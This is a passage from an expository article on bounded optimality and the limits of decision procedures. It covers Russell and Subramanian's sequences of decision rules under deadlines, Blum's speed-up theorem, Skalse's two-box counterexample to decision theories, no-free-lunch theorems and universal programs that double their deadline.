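Russell and Subramanian leave aside the case where no herald warns the agent of the deadline. In our example, an agent with no warning can't tell when the deadline will come, so it does best to run the quick rule and act immediately, which averages 0.32. A warning at the last moment raises this to 0.38. If the agent learned the deadline at the start of each episode, it could choose the right single rule every time and would average 0.43.

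### Finding the best sequence

With three rules, the designer can try everything. With forty, there are far too many orders to go through, but a few facts reduce the number:

- A worse rule should never come after a better one. The machine would ignore its answer, and it would delay whatever came next.
- A slow rule should never come before a rule that is both faster and better, for a similar reason.
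- Adding a better rule at the end never does any harm, because the agent can still act on an earlier answer when the herald comes.

The designer therefore only has to decide which rules to include, and can then sort them by quality. With forty rules, that still leaves 2^40 possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and uses those solutions to solve larger ones. Their method fills in a table with the value of the best sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time. Computing each entry only requires comparing earlier entries.

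For n rules with a total running time of L, this takes on the order of n² × L steps. If forty rules take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, L is 820 and the number of steps is about 1.3 million. The number of steps doesn't depend on L if the deadline is evenly spread over a range of times, or if its chance of coming in the next second stays the same however long the agent has waited.

A weakness of the general method is that L counts time steps, so measuring the same rules in milliseconds instead of seconds would make the table a thousand times longer. Rounding the numbers gives a nearly optimal answer much faster. Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the general problem is hard, but they report a 1994 result by John Binder for a designer who can learn about the deadline only by asking for P(t) at one time after another. In the worst case, any method needs exponentially many questions.

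### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to bins. The right bin is worth 1 and the wrong bin 0. The machine can also put a letter in a reject bin, which takes no time and is worth at least as much as the wrong bin. The next letter arrives at a random time, which is the deadline for sorting the current one.

The designer had forty neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That gives 59% for one second, 83% for two, 93% for three and 99% for five. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picks the network with a 50% chance of finishing before the next letter arrives, and the other picks the one with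 a 90% chance.

The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when letters came at about six a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. When letters come slowly, the gain comes from rejecting fewer of them. If a sorter's only network takes 5 seconds, it rejects every letter that must be sorted sooner. A sorter that runs a 1-second network first has at least a guess for most of those letters.

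The 50% rule did about as well as the best single network when letters came every 2 seconds or less, but far worse when the average gap was more than 5 seconds. The 90% rule did badly with gaps of up to 3 seconds, but about as well as the best single network with longer gaps. This is partly because the assumed accuracy curve is almost flat after 6 seconds, so choosing too slow a network makes little difference to accuracy.

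In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap at 20 seconds and varied how regular the gaps were. The sequence did about equally well throughout, but its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular. This makes sense because a sequence hedges against uncertainty about the deadline, and there is little uncertainty when letters arrive at regular intervals.

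The 7% depends on the invented accuracy curve and on the designer knowing it exactly. The simulation shows that the gain from sequencing can be worth having, but not how large it would be in a real sorting office.

### Best for which problems?

A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular machine and a particular set of problems, each with a given probability. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but points out that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect. If the designer's expectations are wrong, the program may perform poorly.

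Suppose a designer choosing among the three rules believes that the deadline always comes at 10 seconds, and so installs only the slow rule. If the deadline is in fact spread evenly over the 10 seconds, the agent earns 0.07 per episode but could have earned 0.38. Choosing the quick rule without any analysis would have earned 0.32.

The set of problems can also be too narrow. If it contains a single number n, the best program for the primality bet just prints the right answer. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality coincides with Good's type II rationality when the designer is preparing for only one decision in one situation. Bounded optimality becomes interesting when the same program must face many situations that the designer can't tell apart in advance.

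Das observes that an agent with many tasks has to share its memory and time among them. The best program overall might then do worse at each task than a program designed for that task alone, so someone who tested it on only one task would wrongly conclude that it was badly designed.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply the same idea to people, treating human behaviour as the output of the best program for a limited mind. They insist that any claim of optimality is relative to the environment to which the mind has adapted. They cite an earlier argument by John Anderson and Lael Schooler that forgetting is optimal because, in everyday life, the chance of needing a piece of information falls with time. In a laboratory test where every item is equally likely to come up, the same forgetting looks like a defect. Making optimality relative to an environment guards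 against such mistakes, but it also gives the theorist a lot of freedom, since almost any behaviour is best for some environment. A claim of optimality is therefore informative only if the theorist can identify the environment without looking at the behaviour.

### Who pays the designer?

Das also objects that finding the best program is usually intractable, even when the designer knows exactly which problems to expect. He writes that "the burden still exists", though the designer must now do the hard calculation instead of the agent.

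Das acknowledges that effort spent once is easier to bear than effort spent on every decision. In the example with the evenly spread deadline, the best sequence earns 0.06 more per episode than the quick rule alone. If the designer's effort in finding it were equivalent to losing 600 units of reward, the gain would make up for that after 10,000 episodes, or about 28 hours for a machine that sorts six letters a minute.

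But the saving only helps if the search for the best program is feasible. For sequences of known rules it is, as the 1.3 million steps show. For chess, the designer would have to search a set of programs so large that its size is a number with 20 million digits, and no number of games would justify that. Some cases in between are also hard. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company knows exactly what each of its algorithms would save, but dividing time among them is still NP-complete.

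Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, prove a version of the objection in which the designer is evolution. Some psychologists explain how people decide so quickly by supposing that evolution gave them good decision procedures that need little computation. In the model, there is a list of situations and a score for each way of acting in them. Evolution must produce a mind whose average score reaches a set level and whose use of resources stays under a limit. They prove that this problem is NP-hard. Random mutation and selection face the same difficulty because they are also a kind of computation.

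By contrast, it is easy to specify a mind that goes through every possible act and takes the best one. The description is short and the same for every situation, but the mind would be far too slow to use. The search for a good act has to happen either while the agent is deciding or largely beforehand.

Settling for less than the best does not automatically avoid the difficulty, because the required score in Rich and colleagues' model can stand for "good enough" as well as for "optimal". *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reaches a similar result for toolboxes of simple heuristics, and finds that letting the toolbox evolve together with its environment doesn't help.

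These results also concern the worst case. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is somehow "friendly", in that the tasks minds face tend to be ones they can handle, but they say this is not yet an explanation.

Icard answers the objection by treating optimality as a standard applied from outside. The agent need not calculate which program is best, or even aim for it. Lewis and colleagues likewise regard optimization as a theorist's tool for predicting what a well-adapted mind would do. This seems right for comparing programs. One can say that a sequence worth 0.38 is better than a rule worth 0.32 without knowing whether some third program is worth 0.45. But a standard nobody can meet is not much help to a designer deciding what to build. Das advises using the best program found so far and testing it on problems as close as possible to the real ones.

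### Learning the rules from experience

Russell and Subramanian partly answer both objections by learning from examples instead of assuming that the designer knows everything. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm uses a collection of past episodes to produce a rule and an estimate of the rule's quality. The designer then builds a program from these rules as before.

The guarantee depends on two error limits. Each learned rule has a quality within ε of the best rule with the same running time, except with probability δ. Each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, except with probability δ_q. Their theorem says that the resulting program l then satisfies

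V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program.

The ε is included because the learned rules may be slightly worse than the best ones. The estimation error is counted twice because the designer may overrate the program he picks and underrate the one he should have picked. If learned rules are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01, the program loses at most 0.04 per episode. The errors don't add up along a sequence, since the agent acts on the output of only one rule in each episode.

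(The proof seems to need accurate estimates for every rule that the designer might pick, and not just for the m rules in the best program. It is therefore safer to let m be the number of rules available.)

Estimating the networks' accuracy takes a reasonable number of examples. By a standard bound, about 41,500 letters are enough to estimate one network's accuracy to within 0.01, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of error. The same letters can be used for all forty networks, and at six a minute they would arrive in under five days. Finding the rules is harder. The theorem assumes that a learner can get close to the best rule in the class, whatever the environment is like, and Russell and Subramanian can cite such results only for some classes. So the theorem doesn't refute Das's point about intractability, which still holds where learning good rules isn't feasible.

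It also answers only part of the question about which problems to expect. The designer no longer has to describe the letters, because the examples represent them, but the running times and the distribution of deadlines still have to be known. Russell and Subramanian left learning those for later work. In the three-rule example, a mistaken belief about the deadline cost 0.31 per episode, nearly eight times the 0.04 that the theorem allows for errors about the rules. (They also construct a universal program that needs no such belief, in exchange for a faster machine.)

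Future problems must also resemble past ones. Russell and Subramanian think this requirement is too restrictive, partly because what an agent learns can change the problems it meets later. For example, a trading program that learns to exploit a pattern in prices may remove the pattern.

Finally, the learner in the theorem is separate from the agent, and the learner's use of time and memory doesn't reduce the payoff. An agent that had to learn on its own machine would use the same memory to improve its program and to run it. Russell and Subramanian suggest that if there isn't enough memory for both, such an agent may have no stable best program and would have to keep rewriting itself as its current version became obsolete.

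## Why is no single procedure best for every problem?

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine and a particular set of problems. A designer who doesn't know which problems to expect would rather have a procedure that does at least as well as any other on every problem, but no such procedure exists. There are several arguments for this, and some prove less than they seem to.

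Time pressure is the most obvious obstacle to a single best procedure, since the best rule in the three-rule example changed with the deadline. But that example shows only that none of the three rules is best for every deadline. A procedure that reads the deadline first and then picks the right rule would seem to beat all three.

A procedure that picks a rule to suit each deadline can still lose to a simpler agent, because picking takes time. Suppose it takes one second. With a deadline of 5.5 seconds, the procedure has 4.5 seconds left, so it has to use the quick rule and earns 0.4. An agent that runs the medium rule straight away earns 0.6. A faster way of picking would lose less often, and a very clever one might never lose. To rule that out, we need an argument that applies to every procedure.

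### A deadline made for one procedure

Take any procedure X and a question with two possible answers, such as whether a number is prime. The payoff is 1 for the right answer by the deadline and 0 otherwise. Suppose X takes 500 steps on a particular number and has no information about the deadline. If the deadline falls at 499 steps, X's payoff is 0.

A program that always answers "prime" finishes almost at once, and so does one that always answers "not prime". One of the two is right about this number, so it earns 1.

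A programmer could make X answer sooner, but the deadline could still fall just before the new version finishes. X can avoid this only by answering as quickly as the two simple programs do, which leaves no time to read the number. It would then give the same answer for every number, so it must be wrong about some of them, and the simple program that gives the opposite answer does better on those.

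If X learns the deadline at the start, it can adapt. Told that it has 100 steps, it can plan to finish in exactly 100. But a machine that reads one symbol per step can read at most 100 symbols in that time, and the input may be longer. Suppose the input is a string of 1,000 binary digits, and the question is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the right answer. Here is how to find a string that defeats X:

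1. Run X on a string of 1,000 zeros and note which digits it reads. There are at most 100 of them.
2. If X answers "odd", or doesn't answer in time, it fails on this string. A program that always answers "even" succeeds.
3. If X answers "even", change one of the digits it didn't read to a 1. The right answer is now "odd". X reads the same digits as before, finds the same zeros and answers "even" again. A program that always answers "odd" succeeds.

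Tossing coins helps X only a little. On the string of zeros, X reads at most a tenth of the digits in any run, so there is some digit that it reads with a probability of 10% or less. Let p be X's chance of answering "even" on this string. If that digit changes to a 1, X's chance of answering "odd" is at most (1 − p) + 0.1. X's chances of being right on the two strings therefore add up to at most 1.1, so on one of them it is right at most 55% of the time, while one of the two fixed answers is always right on that string.

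The forum post *How can we compare decision theories?* describes a similar argument about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The best strategy against an opponent who always defects is to always defect. But a strategy that starts by defecting does worse than it could against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. So no strategy is best against every opponent.

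These arguments rule out a procedure that is best on every input. But the programs that beat X are not good programs, and someone who hadn't counted the 1s would have had no reason to choose "always odd" for that string. There can still be a program that is best on average. For example, if 90% of strings are all zeros and the rest are random, always answering "even" is right 95% of the time. No program limited to 100 steps can do better, because a random string with unread digits is equally likely to have an odd or even number of 1s.

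X also missed the hidden deadline by only one step, so it would have met the deadline on a slightly faster computer. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a procedure that is at most a fixed factor slower than the best program, which is what universal search tries to achieve.

### Blum's speed-up theorem

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best program. His theorem holds for running time, memory and almost any other reasonable measure of the resources a program uses. The measure has to meet only two conditions. It must have a definite value for a program on an input exactly when the program eventually stops on that input, and there must be a mechanical way to check whether that value equals a given number.

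Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, state the theorem in roughly this form. For every computable function r, there is a computable function f such that, for every program P that computes f, there is another program Q that computes f and satisfies

cost of P on n ≥ r(cost of Q on n), for all but finitely many inputs n

The order of the choices matters. The size of the speed-up, r, is chosen first, and f depends on it. f then stays fixed while P and Q vary. Both Q and the point beyond which Q is faster depend on P.

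Suppose that r(t) = 2^t. If P takes 2^1000 steps on some sufficiently large input, Q takes at most 1,000. Q also computes f, so the theorem applies to it too. A third program takes fewer than 10 steps where Q takes 1,000, again if the input is large enough, and this series of ever faster programs has no end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem first for memory, measured by the number of tape cells a Turing machine uses. The proof starts with a numbered list of all possible machines and an allowance h for which h(n) is always greater than r(h(n − 1)). With r(t) = 2^t, the allowances could begin 1, 3, 9, 513, and the next one would have 155 digits.

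The proof then defines f one input at a time. For input n, it looks for the lowest-numbered machine i, among those numbered below n, that is not yet crossed off and that uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on this input. If there is one, the proof sets f(n) to that machine's answer plus 1 and crosses the machine off. Otherwise, it sets f(n) to 0.

Every crossed-off machine is wrong about f on at least one input, so a machine i that computes f is never crossed off. It must therefore use at least h(n − i) cells on all large inputs.

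But a program can save memory by storing a table of what happened to the first k machines. It then simulates only the later machines, which have smaller allowances, and needs only h(n − k) cells. A program with k = i + 1 beats machine i, because it uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells on large inputs, while machine i uses at least h(n − i), which is greater than r(h(n − i − 1)). Every program is on the list, so a program with a longer table can always beat it.

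Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that, for some functions, a faster computer has no advantage. One computer might carry out an astronomical number of operations per second and another only one operation every hundred years. Whatever program the fast computer runs, another program computes the same function sooner on the slow computer, once the inputs are large enough.

This has little practical use, because to fill in the table a programmer would have to know when the last crossing-off among the first k machines happens, and the proof provides no way to find out. A machine that has not been crossed off after a million inputs might be crossed off at the next one, or never. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that this is unavoidable for large speed-ups: no program can list programs for f so that every program for f has a much faster one on the list. Van Emde Boas's *Ten Years of Speedup* surveys later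 work on the theorem and relates it to similar phenomena in logic, where a stronger set of axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every function. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that many functions have nearly optimal programs, which no other program improves on by more than a certain factor. And the theorem concerns only large inputs. For any single input, some program has the shortest running time, because running times are whole numbers and can't decrease forever.

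This limits what the theorem means for an agent whose payoff falls as its computing time rises. Suppose the agent has to compute f on random inputs, and large inputs are very rare. A program that is faster on inputs above a trillion may be slower on all the others because of its longer table. It could then have a lower average payoff than the program it speeds up. So there can be a best program for this agent even if f has no fastest program on large inputs.

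### Ever better programs

Average payoffs can also fail to have a maximum. This can happen when payoffs are discounted by computation time, because waiting then makes losses smaller. Suppose an agent has to press a button that costs it $100, and each step it computes beforehand multiplies the loss by 0.99. If it never presses the button, it loses the full $100. A program that waits 100 steps loses about $37, and one that waits 1,000 steps loses less than half a cent. Waiting one more step always reduces the loss but never to zero, so no program is best.

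Something similar can happen when the agent is trying to give right answers. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose all programs are numbered, and an agent faces program n with probability 1/2^n and earns 1 for correctly answering whether that program stops. For any k, some program contains a table of the first k answers and earns at least 1 − 1/2^k on average, which is over 0.999 with ten answers. No program is right about every n, so every program earns less than 1 on average, and another with a long enough table earns more. There is therefore no best program.

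Both examples work only if program size is unlimited. A machine with finite memory always has a best program, as the chess computer did. In the button example, a machine whose entire memory is 10 bits has only 1,024 possible states. If it returns to one of them without any new input, it will repeat the same loop forever. It therefore can't wait more than 1,024 steps and still press the button, so its loss can't fall below a certain amount. Finite memory also ends the series of speed-ups in Blum's theorem, because the tables eventually become too large to fit.

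The guarantee that a best program exists applies only to average performance over a given set of problems, so it doesn't conflict with the argument about deadlines.

### Skalse's two boxes

The deadline argument relied on X being slow or unable to read its whole input. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives an argument that needs no time limit. He supposes that followers of a decision theory he calls XDT do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem, and then builds a problem around XDT.

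The agent can take one of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. If XDT permits taking the opaque box in this very problem, that box is empty, and otherwise it contains $2,000. The agent knows all this. There are three possibilities:

| XDT permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of XDT gets | Another agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
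| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, someone who does the opposite of what XDT recommends ends up $1,000 richer than someone who follows it. In the last row, a follower who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anyone, but XDT doesn't ensure that he takes it. Adding a special instruction to XDT for this problem would make it a different theory, and the same recipe would produce a new problem for that theory. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's initial probabilities, the recipe can take those into account.

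Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. Someone must also be able to work out what XDT permits in order to fill the boxes. But Skalse points out that if this were impossible, nobody could follow XDT either.

Skalse's problem resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world, recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both. Its defenders admit that agents who take one box tend to get richer, but reply that the predictor gave those agents better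 options. In Skalse's problem, nobody has to predict the agent and the boxes contain the same amounts whoever is choosing, so this reply fails.

However, the agents differ in what they can compute before choosing. Someone who doesn't follow XDT can work out what it permits, and so learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. A follower of XDT can't learn this first, because he makes his decision by doing that calculation. Working out what XDT permits and then choosing takes slightly longer than following XDT, so it would fail under a tight enough deadline. But an agent who always takes opaque boxes needs no calculation, and if XDT permits only the transparent box, this agent gets the $2,000 by luck, like the program that always answered "odd".

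### Are the agents facing the same problem?

One of the replies that Skalse considers is that followers of XDT and their rivals aren't really facing the same problem. He distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if the environments work in the same way, with the same states, acts, consequences and utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
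- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In the two-box problem, followers of XDT and followers of rival theories are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, their situations aren't epistemically equivalent. A follower of XDT knows that if he takes the opaque box, XDT must have permitted it, so the box must be empty. For a follower of another theory, taking the opaque box is no evidence that it is empty. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, no one has done better than XDT's followers on the same problem.

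This reply also affects Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows that she follows evidential decision theory can predict that she will take only the opaque box, and infer that it contains $1,000,000. An agent who knows that he follows causal decision theory can infer that the box is empty. Because their beliefs differ, by this standard they face different problems, and comparing their winnings doesn't settle which theory is better. If they can't predict their own choices, they could face the same problem. Skalse notes that people may find this consequence for Newcomb's problem undesirable.

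Another reply is that XDT gives the right advice even though someone else gets more. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it permits only the transparent box, and would get nothing if it permitted only the opaque box. No theory can earn its followers more than $1,000 in the problem built around it, so a designer choosing a theory to install has no reason to regret choosing XDT.

Skalse finds this plausible but incomplete. The rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and he doesn't see how that makes sense unless the two agents face different problems. A designer can avoid the difficulty by asking only which theory to install. The designer then no longer expects the theory to earn at least as much as every rival in every problem.

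In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) also consider it unrealistic to expect one theory to do best on every problem, because for any theory, some problem rewards agents simply for using a different one. They look for a more serious failure, in which an agent gives money away even though it could have walked away without losing anything.

In their main example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he buys therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. But a buyer who follows causal decision theory reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one box must have money in it. He therefore gives one of the boxes at least a 50% chance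 of containing $3, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it.

Defenders of causal decision theory could answer in several ways, for example by saying that a buyer could toss a coin to become unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a version in which the seller empties both boxes if she sees the buyer doing this. Whether or not these answers work, the example sets a more reasonable standard than Skalse's problem, because an agent can avoid buying boxes that lose it money but can't avoid being outdone by a rival in some specially constructed problem.

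### Is a charge for time fair?

People who compare decision theories usually want to exclude problems that single out one theory. *How can we compare decision theories?* gives a blatant example in which one envelope contains $1 billion if the agent does not use theory A, and the other contains $1,000. In a fair problem, the payoff depends on what the agent does, not on which decision theory it follows.

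This is harder to apply than it sounds. If two theories differ, then in some situation one must recommend act A and the other act B. In the same post's second pair of envelopes, an observer simulates the agent in that situation and puts $1,000,000 in an envelope if the simulated agent chose B. The payoff depends on what the agent would do, but in a different problem from the one it now faces. A commenter replies that an agent who knew the odds of meeting each situation could take both into account, and that the theory with the best average result can be the best theory even if it sometimes loses.

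*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends comparing theories only on fair problems, and argues that critics of this restriction wouldn't judge any other method of making decisions so strictly. The more sceptical *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things one might mean by calling a theory better, and the ranking of theories can depend on which is meant. For instance, one could compare people who make the choices a theory favours, or people who actually apply the theory. If a demon punishes anyone who applies the theory, it looks bad in the second comparison but not necessarily in the first.

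A charge for time raises the question of fairness in a milder form, because two players of the primality bet can both pass and still receive different amounts if one takes longer to decide. If "what the agent does" covers only the final act, every charge for time and every deadline is unfair.

It seems more sensible to count when an agent acts as part of what it does, as Russell and Subramanian's agent functions do. An observer could then calculate the payoff from the agent's answer and the time it took, without knowing the agent's theory. Agents that give the same answer after the same time get the same payoff, whether or not they spent that time calculating expected utilities.

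Penalties for memory use are a less clear case. Two agents could give the same answer at the same moment and still receive different penalties, so timing their answers isn't enough. Treating all agents that use the same amount of memory alike doesn't make the penalty fair, because a penalty for running one particular program also treats all agents that run it alike, and nobody would call that fair. The difference seems to be that memory has other uses, so it would have a price even if nobody cared how agents made decisions. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* adds that agents may themselves have preferences about how complex or risky their methods are, which would make the effort of deciding one of the outcomes for them.

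Even if we consider only fair problems, procedure X is still not best for every one. The deadline of 499 steps applies equally to every program. Someone chose it because X takes 500 steps, but the rule doesn't mention X. Fairness limits how a payoff can depend on the agent, but not which problems the agent will meet. A designer can discount a problem like this one only by judging it unlikely.

### No free lunch

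Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that a large class of search methods all have the same average performance when every problem is equally likely. A designer who has no idea which problems are likely therefore can't choose among these methods by treating all problems as equally likely and comparing averages.

Their searcher has a finite set of places to look. An unknown function f gives each place one of a finite number of values, and the searcher wants to find a good value in m looks. A search method uses the places and values seen so far to choose the next place, which must be a new one. Let d be a sequence of m values that the searcher might find. For any two methods a₁ and a₂:

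sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₁) = sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₂)

Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for every method.

A case with three digging sites shows why. Each site either has gold or doesn't, so there are eight possible maps, and a robot has time to dig at two sites. One plan is to dig at site 1 and then at site 2. Another is to dig at site 1, then at site 2 if there was gold and at site 3 if there wasn't. With either plan, the robot finds gold twice on two of the maps, once on four and not at all on two. Responding to what the robot finds doesn't help, because each unexplored site has gold on half of the maps that fit those findings.

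Averaged over all functions, a method that moves toward higher values is no better at finding the maximum than one that moves toward lower values, and neither is better than random search. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on average across the rest.

Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different places the searcher looks at, and explicitly leave out measures based on clock time. They therefore ignore the computation used to choose where to look next, which matters a great deal if computation reduces the agent's payoff. Since every method finds equally good values on average, the one that computes least between looks then has the highest average payoff.

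Most objections to the theorem concern the uniform average. Nearly all the functions it covers have no pattern. If each of 100 sites either has gold or doesn't, there are 2^100 possible maps. There are fewer than 2^50 programs shorter than 50 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand trillion of these maps. Real maps do have patterns, because gold tends to lie near other gold. The average gives almost all its weight to worlds where no learning could work, and it is hard to see why a designer should care about performance there.

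Igel and Toussaint (2004) state in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that, when every function in a set is equally likely, all methods have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging the values of any of its functions among the places always gives a function in the set.

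Suppose there are four sites in a row, and two have gold. The six possible pairs form a set that is closed under permutation. If they are equally likely, each site has gold half the time, so a robot with one dig has the same chance of finding gold wherever it digs. Now suppose the two sites with gold are always neighbours, which leaves three equally likely pairs. This set isn't closed, because swapping the contents of two sites could separate the gold. Sites 2 and 3 now have gold two-thirds of the time and the end sites one-third, so the robot should dig at site 2 or 3.

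Wolpert and Macready anticipated much of this criticism. They accept that nobody's real problems come from a uniform distribution, and say that they chose it mainly for theoretical reasons. They point out that the tie also holds for some other distributions, and that it returns if one averages over all possible distributions. They also argue that to benefit from a pattern in the problems, a designer has to know which pattern it is and choose a method that fits it. In the row of four sites, for example, the gold might instead always be at two sites that are *not* neighbours. That pattern also leaves three possible pairs, but now the end sites are the better ones to try.

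The theorem also concerns only averages. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method might do far better than another on a few functions and only slightly worse on many others. Their averages would be equal, but a designer who mainly wanted to avoid disasters could reasonably prefer the first.

According to Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, Wolpert's later work extends the argument to cross-validation, the common practice of comparing methods on data they haven't yet seen and choosing the one that does best. Without some assumption about which problems are likely, choosing the method that does worst would work equally well. People who defend cross-validation by pointing to its decades of success have to assume that future problems will resemble past ones, and the uniform average doesn't support that assumption.

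## How close can one procedure come to the best on every problem?

Procedure X missed its deadline by a single step, so it would have met the deadline on a slightly faster computer. This suggests a more modest goal than being best on every problem. A program could be good enough if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would let it match any rival.

Russell and Subramanian call this asymptotic bounded optimality. Let kM be a copy of machine M that runs k times as fast, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on M in any environment of complexity n. (If the agent has to sort lists, n could be the length of the list.) Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

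V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

The same k has to work for all rivals and all large n. Suppose the payoff falls with time, and one program makes about n² comparisons to sort n items while another makes n × log₂ n. The first takes about 100 times as long on a list of a thousand items and 50,000 times as long on a list of a million. This ratio keeps growing with n, so no fixed k is enough. A third program that also makes n × log₂ n comparisons, but takes seven times as long on each, needs only k = 7 to match the second.

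The definition gives the program a faster machine instead of more time, because these programs decide when to stop and might not use the extra time.

### Doubling the deadline

Russell and Subramanian also want one program that meets this standard under any deadline or charge for time. They call such a program universal, and build it as follows:

1. Find the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on.
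2. Run these programs in that order, each from scratch, and keep the best answer so far.
3. Act on that answer when time runs out, or when the answer is good enough.

The quick rule has quality 0.4 and takes 2 seconds, the medium rule has quality 0.6 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow rule has quality 0.7 and takes 9 seconds. None of them finishes within 1 second. The quick rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, the medium rule for 8, and the slow rule for 16. The universal program therefore runs the quick rule twice, then the medium rule, then the slow one.

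| Quality of answer | Earliest time for any program | Universal program, same machine | Universal program, machine four times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 s | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.6 | 5 s | 9 s | 2.25 s |
| 0.7 | 9 s | 18 s | 4.5 s |

The second run of the quick rule ends at 4 seconds on the original machine and at 1 second on the faster one. On the faster machine, the universal program reaches each level of quality before any specialised program can reach it on the original machine. It therefore does at least as well, whatever the deadline.

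On the original machine, the procedure does slightly worse than the best program. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the procedure has an answer worth 0.4 from 2 to 9 seconds and one worth 0.6 from 9 to 10 seconds, so its value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34. The best sequence, quick then medium, is worth 0.38. The difference is entirely due to running the quick rule twice. A designer could delete the repeat here, but in general the best program for 4 seconds differs from the best one for 2 seconds and can't use its results.

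### Where the four comes from

Suppose a specialised program needs T seconds. The universal program's first long enough run lasts less than 2T seconds, since otherwise the run before it, half as long, would have been enough. The earlier runs together take less time than this one, just as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 16. The total is therefore less than 4T, and a machine four times faster finishes within T. The worst case is a program that needs slightly more than a power of 2. If T is just over 8, the universal program has to complete its 16-second run, which ends at 31 seconds.

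Tripling the length each time would be worse. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 3, 4.5 again for b = 1.5, and lowest at b = 2. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, cite a 1999 proof that no schedule of any kind gets below 4 on a single processor. They find the best factor for m processors:

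(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This gives about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as m grows, so an agent with enough processors loses almost nothing by not knowing the deadline.

### Knowing when to stop

If a warning announces the deadline, the universal program can act when the warning comes. If there is a time penalty instead, nothing interrupts the program, and it would keep starting longer runs. Russell and Subramanian therefore give it an aspiration level at which to stop, like the threshold in Simon's satisficing. They set this level at the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach.

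At a charge of 0.05 per second, the best program is the medium rule, which is worth 0.35 after the charge. The aspiration level is therefore 0.6. On the faster machine, the universal program reaches that level at 2.25 seconds and earns about 0.49. On the original machine, it takes 9 seconds and earns only 0.15, less than the quick rule alone would earn. The universal program therefore needs the fourfold speed-up here, though it could almost do without it under the evenly spread deadline.

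Choosing the aspiration level also requires much of the work that a universal program was supposed to save. A designer who can calculate the right level already knows that the medium rule is best and could have installed that rule directly. Universal programs are more useful as components of a larger system, because the designer can build each part without knowing how much time it will get, and work out separately how to share time among the parts.

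### Running every program at once

The doubling construction also requires someone to find the best program for each deadline. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method, now called universal search or Levin search, that doesn't need those programs. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number may be hard, but checking them takes only one multiplication.

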